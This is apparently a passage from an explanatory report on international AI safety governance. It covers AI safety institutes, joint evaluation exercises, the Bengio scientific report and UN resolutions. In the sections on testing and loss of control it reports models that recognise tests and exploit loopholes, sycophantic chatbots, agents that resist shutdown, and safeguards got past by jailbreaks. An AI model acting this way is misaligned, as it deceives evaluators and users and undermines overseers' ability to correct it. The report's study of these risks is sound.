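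In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to the British institute first. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the omission could be a single decision rather than a policy.

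That reading soon looked too generous. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). There is some logic to this, since a model that can find unknown flaws in government networks is dangerous in anyone's hands, and each additional recipient is another place it could leak from. But Britain is a close ally with a more experienced team of testers, so the delay also had a drawback for the Americans.

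The administration reversed its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report from 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

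Narayan credited weeks of talks, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's version of the report.

A legal duty to submit models, as Newton-Rex proposes, would help against a reluctant company, but it would have done little in this dispute. Parliament could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, so it would not have broken such a law. And if the US government forbids a company from sharing a model, the company will almost certainly obey its own government first. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) calls the institute highly effective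 but argues that its way of working, which depends on early access, has been under threat.

### Whether the remit is too narrow

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argue that safety evaluations are not enough to show that a model is safe. Their reasons, as summarised by Araujo and colleagues, are that developers can game some of the tests, the tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and a model tested in isolation may behave differently in a hospital or a bank. Interest groups in the United States complain instead that attention to safety slows innovation and helps China.

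The complaint about isolated tests is correct, and the institutes say much the same in their own disclaimers. It is less clear that the institutes should do the additional work themselves. Most governments already have health regulators, who know more about hospitals than a team of hacking experts does, but in 2023 few had anyone who could test a frontier model. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes publish their order of priorities, which would at least show critics what the institutes had decided to leave to others. An institute without the power to delay releases can do little to slow innovation.

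### Whether the institutes duplicate other bodies

Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization already write technical standards, with established procedures and wide membership. The first institutes all belonged to rich countries, and China has pushed for international cooperation to run mainly through the UN. Each new institute also risks repeating the same general tests.

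The usual reply is that the institutes can develop methods quickly and pass the good ones on, while standards bodies consult widely and take a long time. Speed matters because a test can go out of date in a month, as Cooling Tower did. The institutes have already shared methods this way to some extent. The American institute used the British software, Inspect, in its hacking tests of o1 without waiting for a formal standard. Working faster does not resolve the complaint about representation, though, because a country outside the group still has no say in which risks the institutes measure.

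Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes specialise to avoid duplicating work. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, could work on overseeing computing power because of their role in making chips. The 2026 dispute supports keeping some overlap, because a country that had left all frontier testing to Britain would have learned nothing about Mythos 5.1.

### Whether they are too close to the industry

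The institutes need the AI companies' cooperation, often recruit from them and share findings with them first. Critics fear that this will lead officials to be lenient with developers, and that ministers will cite voluntary testing as a reason not to legislate. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest at considerable cost to himself.

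The institute's record gives little sign that it flatters developers. It reports major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, one of its closest partners. The secrecy is harder to assess. The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, and the New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that gave instructions for making anthrax. Naming it could have helped an attacker, but customers who don't know the name cannot avoid the product, and the developer faces less pressure to fix it.

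Araujo and colleagues think the better protection is to leave regulation to other agencies, so that an institute can work closely with companies while those agencies hold them to account. They concede that a regulator with its own technical experts might write better rules. Britain has only half of the first arrangement, because no regulator can demand a model on the institute's behalf.

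## The international network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments began planning to link their institutes, most of which were only a few months old. The leaders of ten countries and the EU set out the idea in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to their declaration. They wrote that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. They expressed only a "shared ambition" for the network itself. The UK government overstated the text when it announced on the same day that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" a network.

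US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the network at the AI Seoul Summit, and its members first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute as chair.

### The ten members

The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but took part only through the EU.

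Kenya had not signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed in September that Kenya would be the last of the initial members. CSIS gives no reason, and Kenya had not yet said whether it would set up an institute. It was most likely included for representation, since without Kenya, a network that promised to share the benefits of AI with countries "at all stages of development" would have had only rich members.

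India and Kenya both backed the ministerial statement at the AI Seoul Summit, but only Kenya joined the network. China did not join either. TIME called its absence notable and reported that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, in a recorded message to the network's meeting, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". Chinese developers were already close to the frontier. On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1.

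### What the members agreed in San Francisco

The members adopted a mission statement with four areas of work, which NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* summarises:

- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing and evaluation
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- inclusion of more countries, and sharing of information

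Common ways of interpreting test results would be especially useful to governments that want shared rules, because two countries can run the same test and still disagree about whether the score indicates danger.

The members also endorsed the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which the EU AI Office coordinated with Britain, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). They agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Actionable" is the most specific of these criteria. It means that assessors estimate a risk against criteria such as thresholds, and that someone can decide in advance how much risk to tolerate and which safeguards should follow. But the members proposed no thresholds, and each kept the "flexibility" to assess risks in its own way.

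Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, or AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They were concerned about fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material.

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million for one fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
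| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies support | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These amounts total about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money. The American contribution also covered general capacity building in USAID's partner countries, so less than the total was for research on synthetic content. The money was not for testing dangerous capabilities, which is central to the institutes' work.

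### The pilot test of Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that they wanted to compare their methods and did not expect to learn much about the model. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and admitted that at least two were probably too easy to distinguish good models. This was reasonable for a trial run, because institutes that cannot agree on a score for school arithmetic are unlikely to agree on one for more difficult subjects such as biological weapons.

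The teams met weekly and recorded settings such as the randomness of the model's output and the maximum length of its answers. They used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

On the arithmetic benchmark, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the American score was 96.4% and Singapore's first score was 89.9%. The British score was 94.8%.

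The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and found that the gap came from length limits and parsing. A length limit can stop a model that reasons at length before it states its answer. Parsing software, which extracts the final answer from the text, can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. After the teams corrected these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The second benchmark tested reading comprehension. It included questions the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer. Here the scores differed because the teams had deliberately chosen different prompts.

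| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3% |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5% |
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive, after extra work on the prompt | 82.7% |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

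F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that copies out the whole passage has high recall but low precision, so its F1 score is low.

Chance does not explain the gap of more than nine percentage points between the British and American results, because both margins of error were less than half a point. The American team used both step-by-step reasoning and more detailed instructions, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much each contributed. The British and Singaporean set-ups differed mainly in the four examples, which probably account for much of the four-point gap between their results.

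Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team wrote its examples of reasoning in English even when testing other languages, which may have caused part of the difference.

### Why comparable tests matter for shared thresholds

At Seoul, ministers had hoped to identify shared thresholds for severe risk. If they had set one at 80% on the reading benchmark, the American institute would have reported that Llama had crossed it, and the British and Singaporean institutes would have reported that it had not, even though none of them had made a mistake. A shared threshold therefore has to specify the prompt, settings and scoring method as well as the number. Otherwise a developer can stay below the threshold by using a poor prompt.

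Using one fixed prompt for every model does not fully solve the problem, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's present name, NAAIMES, recommends that testers always use the same scoring but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find out the most that a model can do. This maximum is usually what matters for a safety threshold, since an attacker will also try to get the most out of a model. But the score then depends partly on the testers' skill, so an inexperienced national team may report that a dangerous model is safe.

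The pilot gives some grounds for optimism, because the teams resolved the arithmetic discrepancy within weeks by sharing their code and records. This was easy because the model and the tests were public. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that governments might not want to share results that touch on national security, such as tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. A shared threshold would be most useful for these same results.

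### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in languages ranging from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore led the work, and every member except the United States took part.

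The institutes took about 700 English prompts and translated most of them into nine other languages. Many were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or violations of intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, and some were harmless. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia independently repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones. A third AI model judged the responses, and people then checked its judgments.

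Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, although results in every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of those in English. They were also weaker in Mandarin and Japanese, for which developers have plenty of training data. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes began with a warning but still gave some of the harmful instructions. An automated judge could misclassify such a response as a refusal, and Vij and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the subtler cases.

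The numbers are only indicative, because most languages had few human reviewers, the results came from a single run in each language, and some translations fitted the local culture poorly. The report also does not identify which model got which score, so customers cannot use it to choose between them. Still, the exercise is a good argument for the network, because few institutes have staff who can judge a response in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili.

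### Testing agents, and Kenya's part in it

The third exercise covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists the same nine participants, again without the United States, and covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots because they use tools, so testers also have to build the computer environment in which an agent works. The cybersecurity researchers devoted one appendix to variations in their prompts, which had already caused trouble in the pilot, and another to bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which such tests run.

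Adan also co-wrote a later study of who did what in the three exercises, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Singapore and Britain led the agent tests. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. This was a larger role than in earlier work, when Kenya mainly did annotation. But the study found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

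A country that supplies questions for someone else's test cannot necessarily repeat the test or check the result. Adan and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve African evaluation projects, where teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or access to models had at most partial independence. The study relies on published documents, so Kenya may be able to do more than they show. Even so, capacity building that stops at translating and writing test tasks would leave a government dependent on other countries' results.

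### The new name and the first guide

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler explanation is that the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

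The United States hosted the San Diego meeting and remained a member, but described the network's purpose differently from Britain. Britain's AI minister spoke of building trust, while the American agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This probably makes Chinese membership even less likely.

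In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and report the uncertainty in the results. These rules are sensible, but researchers in most other sciences would take them for granted. The members left open how much evaluators should publish and whether evaluators should base tests on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured capability could lead to harm. Without one, it is hard to say which score should count as a threshold.

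The members completed their first best practice guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests. Testers who tune their prompts, as the American team did in the pilot, should use different questions for tuning and for the final score. As a rough split, NAAIMES suggests a handful of questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. Testers should also record all their settings, check automated judges against human ones, and look for signs that a model has cheated or noticed that it is being tested.

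The guide does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Governments need these tests to judge the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, although the members had named this as a priority in 2024. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

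### The advice at the launch and what members did

Before the San Francisco meeting, several researchers advised the members on how to organise the network. Microsoft funded the CSIS paper, which is relevant because the institutes test AI companies' products.

| Issue | Advice in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Adan and colleagues: a small one, with permanent posts for the most developed institutes and rotating posts for others | Britain acts as coordinator |
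| Leadership | CSIS: influence in proportion to contribution, with the United States earning the lead | The United States chaired first; Britain now coordinates |
| Membership | Both: admit more countries, but with tiers or a test of expertise | The same ten members |
| Division of labour | CSIS: no fixed roles yet, but more responsibility for mature institutes | Singapore and Britain led the later exercises, and others contributed languages, tasks and analysis |
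| Standards | Atlantic Council: develop common metrics and work with standards bodies | One guide, on automated tests |

The members ended up following the leadership principle CSIS proposed, but without the result CSIS wanted. The United States did not take part in the second and third exercises, and the countries that did more of the work gained more influence. The secretariat that Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would probably have had permanent American and British posts, making it heavily dependent on the American government, whose interest soon changed. Having Britain take over coordination was less ambitious but kept the work going.

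The argument for keeping the network small was that a larger group would work more slowly and include countries with less expertise. But even with ten members, the network took 20 months to produce a guide to the simplest kind of test. Adan and colleagues had suggested inviting Chinese institutions or scientists as observers. This would have given members some contact with testers in China, one of the two main countries building frontier AI, without sharing sensitive material with the Chinese government.

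They also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, because the information is sensitive and the network has no power over developers. Access therefore remained a matter between individual governments and companies, so coordinating the network gave Britain no right to the models or the American results during its dispute with Washington in September 2026.

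## The international scientific report on AI safety

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support an account of what scientists know about the dangers of advanced AI, broader than the AI safety institutes' tests of individual models. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, to chair the work. His team published an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

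### Who writes it and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for preparing the report. The report describes the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio appoints the writers, sets the scope and decides the final wording. A panel of experts comments on the drafts but cannot block any of the text. At first, 30 countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a panel member, and the OECD joined them for the full report. The report may cite research that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review.

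Some of the panel's experts are not scientists. The UK government's July 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, shows that the American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department and Italy's was a legal expert for its government's undersecretary for digital transformation. This is less of a problem because the panel has no veto.

Giving one person the final say has an obvious drawback, especially as Bengio has often warned of catastrophic risks from AI. However, he did appoint people who disagree with him. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists among its senior advisers Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such predictions.

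Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu then reviewed drafts of the full report. OpenAI reviewed the second edition, but no Chinese developer did.

### How the climate panel does it

The UK government said that the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had inspired these rules. But the two processes differ in what governments approve. Every IPCC report comes with a summary for policymakers, which governments must approve through "detailed line-by-line discussion and agreement", according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. An IPCC lead author describes in ECO Magazine a gruelling session that lasts five days, and often a sixth, with 195 governments entitled to take part. The Climate Service Center Germany's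 *IPCC AR6 made easy* says that the scientists decide whether the governments' amendments are correct.

The main benefit of government approval is political weight. De Pryck and Hulme (2022) write in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summary gives governments ownership of its content. Ministers cannot easily dismiss findings that their own delegations accepted word by word.

The drawback is that governments can keep out findings they dislike. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* relays a journalist's account of one such session. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line stayed out. The scientists' control over amendments lets them reject false sentences, but they can't insist that a true sentence be included when a government objects.

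Governments do not approve Bengio's report line by line, so none can force changes to it, but this also means that none has agreed to its findings. The full report appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. It covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the summit's final statement mentioned none of them. Line-by-line approval might not have changed the statement, because France had chosen other priorities, but it would have given diplomats agreed wording to use.

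Bengio's process is also much faster. His team produced the interim report six months after Bletchley, while a full round of IPCC assessments takes several years. The approval session takes only about a week of that time, and drafting and review take much more. According to the IPCC (2024), its authors reply in writing to every comment on their first two drafts and later publish the replies. Bengio's writers consider comments and use them "where appropriate", so outsiders cannot see which objections they rejected or why.

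Bengio could therefore probably have added an approval session without much delay. The bigger drawback would have been losing control of the wording, on a subject where governments disagree about which dangers are real.

### The interim report of May 2024

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes.

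| Class of risk | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to cause harm on purpose | Scams, fake pornography, disinformation, hacking, biological weapons |
| Malfunctions | AI causes harm that its users did not intend | Biased decisions, products that users misunderstand, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Harm comes from wide use of AI across society | Job losses, dependence on a few companies and countries, energy use, loss of privacy, copyright infringement |

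Of these risks, scams and biased outputs were already well documented, while biological weapons and loss of control were dangers that some experts considered possible.

The chapter on testing is probably the most useful for governments, since most plans for governing AI assume that somebody can measure what a model can do. Testers mainly give a model a range of inputs and look at the outputs. The international scientific report calls these tests "spot checks". They often miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities, because the model may behave differently with other users, or after someone has modified it or connected it to new tools. Looking inside the model would help, but a model can have trillions of components, and even its developers understand little about how they work. Outside auditors often lack the access they need for a rigorous assessment.

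The report gave no more reason for confidence in safeguards. Developers can train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them, but attackers can typically find new ones with low to moderate effort. The American and British institutes confirmed this five months later when they got past Claude's safeguards. The report concluded that no known method gives strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI.

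### The dispute over the pace of progress

The experts disagreed most about how fast AI would improve. Developers had been using about four times more computing power each year to train their leading models. If this continued, by the end of 2026 some models would be trained with 40 to 100 times more computing power than the largest models of 2023.

Some researchers thought that this growth, perhaps with a few moderately new ideas, could produce systems that match humans at most cognitive tasks. Others argued that current methods lack essential parts of intelligence, such as common sense and an understanding of cause and effect. They thought that more computing power would not supply these, and that the necessary breakthroughs could take many years.

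Past results did not settle whether AI abilities develop gradually or suddenly. Average scores across large sets of tests rose fairly predictably as models grew, but some individual abilities, such as adding large numbers, seemed to appear suddenly. Other researchers found that some of these jumps became gradual when they measured progress on a finer scale. The question matters for safety because a government can prepare for a dangerous ability that develops gradually but may get no warning of one that appears suddenly.

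### The dispute over loss of control

The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, described loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system, even when it is clearly causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 could not cause this. They disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

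One argument for concern is based on what models already do. Chatbots adjust their stated opinions to match the user's, regardless of the truth, because users give better feedback when they do. A more capable system has more ways to achieve its objective without doing what its developer wanted. But the report also noted that better training had made some of the more capable systems easier to control.

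Another argument comes from mathematical models of idealised agents that plan ahead to reach a goal. Many of these agents resist being switched off and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. However, most of this work assumes that the goal is random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. According to the report, evidence from more realistic settings supports the argument only weakly.

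The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI added that permanently losing control of an AI system would not necessarily be catastrophic. It gave the example of computer viruses, which have spread beyond anyone's control for decades without bringing down the internet. This comparison is only partly reassuring, since an ordinary virus cannot plan or work out how to defeat the people trying to remove it.

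The report does not give the number of experts who held each view, so "some" could mean a handful or nearly half. IPCC reports, by contrast, use standard terms for the level of confidence in a finding. The second edition partly fills this gap with forecasts and scenarios that draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

### How the panel recorded dissent

The report covers most of the disagreement in its main text, where it sets out the competing views. Panel members who still objected to the near-final draft could also have their objections noted. The appendix to the interim report includes objections only from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

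Seoighe's first objection was that the tone was too negative and might lead policymakers to think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, the regulations that might help, and assessments of a system's human rights effects before anyone builds or deploys it. He called the lack of material on these assessments a significant omission.

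Only one of the more than 30 members dissented, but members had little reason to object formally to a text that did not commit their governments to anything. The full report has no appendix for dissenting views, but it includes a warning that uncertainty about AI can "evoke fatalism", which may be a response to Seoighe's first complaint.

### How the judgements changed

The writers revised several of their conclusions as models improved. The clearest changes concern hacking and biological weapons.

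| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | AI systems had found and exploited some security flaws on their own | AI companies reported that malicious actors, some with links to states, were using AI in real attacks |
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems posed this risk | In tests, an AI system sometimes planned production better than experts with internet access | Several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices |

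The evidence on hacking moved from laboratory demonstrations to real attacks in less than two years. The change on biological weapons is harder to interpret, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists, and may just have become more cautious. The International AI Safety Report noted in January 2025 that making such a weapon still required substantial expertise and resources, and that much of the relevant research was classified. Still, the companies were worried enough to add safeguards before releasing their models.

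The account of testing also became more pessimistic. In 2024 the main difficulty was that test conditions differ from real use. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, so developers could release it without discovering what it can do. This is a serious problem for the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, because their thresholds depend on test results.

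The full report changed less on loss of control. The experts still agreed that current systems could not cause it, although they had seen modest progress towards the necessary abilities, such as evading human oversight. The description of the middle group's view changed from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood", but it is unclear whether the group's opinion had changed or only the wording.

### What the report leaves out

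The interim report did not cover narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, citing lack of time. It acknowledged that narrow systems can also cause harm, for example through biased hiring decisions or car crashes. If the software that rejects the job applicant in Deepak P's example only ranks applications, it falls outside the report's scope.

The second edition is even narrower. Bengio and colleagues focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 report had covered. This took them further from Seoighe's request for more on human rights. They wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a new UN scientific panel. Bengio co-chaired that panel's preliminary report of July 2026, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Dividing the work this way is sensible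 as long as the other assessments are equally rigorous.

The first two reports acknowledged that government rules affect how fast AI advances, but they did not discuss how. This omission is less defensible, because the reports' mandate forbids only policy recommendations. They could have described what research shows about the effects of existing rules.

### Dependence on Britain

The British institute hosted the secretariat for the first two reports, with help from Mila. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) said it would continue to provide the secretariat until countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home. A year later, nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat worked for the British institute, and the British Crown still owned the copyright.

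There is no sign that Britain has used this position to influence the findings, and Bengio's control of the text gives some protection against that. The bigger danger is that a future British government will lose interest, as the American government did in its own institute and in much of the network's joint testing.

The United States may have withdrawn from the report. It still had a nominee on the panel in July 2025, but the second edition lists nominees only from the other 29 countries. The absence of a US nominee somewhat reduces the report's influence in Washington, but it did not stop publication, which is an advantage of a process that needs no government's approval.

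### Evidence that ages quickly

Writing on the full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out the following month, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, it reached a level that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear these results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

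The second edition had a similar problem. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished the British institute's 20-hour simulated cyberattack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the model failed more often than it succeeded, but a minister who relied on the report alone would have had an outdated idea of the danger.

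Bengio responded by publishing shorter updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards and risk management. The IPCC's procedure would make this much harder, because governments would have to negotiate each update.

Faster publication does not help when the next model is released before the research is finished. Bengio calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for better evidence. He describes, but does not recommend, one way to reduce the problem, which is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Any delay in the research would then hold up the developer's release instead of leaving the public exposed to possible risks.

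## The United Nations resolutions, advisory report and Global Digital Compact

Thirty countries nominated experts for Bengio's first report, and the network of AI safety institutes has ten members. Most of the UN's 193 member states had no part in either. In 2024 the UN General Assembly, in which every state has one vote, adopted two resolutions on civilian AI. An advisory body to the Secretary-General, António Guterres, made seven recommendations that September, and world leaders included some of the same ideas in the Global Digital Compact. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, but it still has no power over developers.

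### The American and Chinese resolutions

The United States drafted the first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa but not China, India or Russia. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March. By then more than 120 other states had co-sponsored or backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

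Most of the American text concerns the use of AI to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. On safety, governments encouraged one another to promote testing before deployment and ways for users and outsiders to report flaws, misuse and incidents afterwards. They also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. These clauses do not distinguish frontier developers from other companies, such as those that sell hiring software. The text does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although many of the governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than five months earlier.

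China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July. It had over 140 sponsors and American support (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American text "more general" and said China's focused on capacity building.

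The Chinese text encourages richer members to train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to hand anything over. It asks Guterres to report, using existing resources, on the difficulties developing countries face, and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That phrase suits China, whose companies face American restrictions on advanced chips, and Fu used the occasion to criticise a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. The text has no clause on testing or reporting incidents.

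Both resolutions exclude military uses of AI. This probably made agreement easier, since neither the United States nor China wanted the Assembly's advice on its armed forces. But military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to separate. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital protect its network and help an army attack one, and the resolutions give no guidance on such models.

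Neither resolution is legally binding, and most of the operative paragraphs begin with "encourages" or "calls upon". Both were adopted without a vote, which is weaker evidence of support than it may seem because no government had to vote in favour. Still, the United States and China each backed the other's resolution within four months, which they have not often done on technology.

### The advisory body and the 118 excluded countries

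Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 for 12 months. The UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* lists 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point.

The members found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, they looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

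| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The figure of seven means little, because only G7 countries could join the G7 statement, so no other country could have taken part in the full set. The figure of 118 is more informative, although it also depends on which initiatives the members selected. They left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, including the UNESCO Recommendation, which 193 states had adopted.

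The 118 countries mainly missed out on influence over the agenda, since signing the Bletchley Declaration gave a government no right to see a model or a test result. The advisory body gives examples of topics that matter to some regions but get little attention in the main initiatives, such as access to computing power, control of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

The coordination gap exists inside the UN as well as between other organisations. The members listed 29 documents on AI from the UN and related bodies, none of them binding. They listed another 27 that might apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, such as human rights and trade treaties, but somebody has to work out what they mean for AI. The main standards bodies had adopted 117 technical standards on AI by June 2024, compared with three in 2018, without agreeing on what words like "safety" and "fairness" mean.

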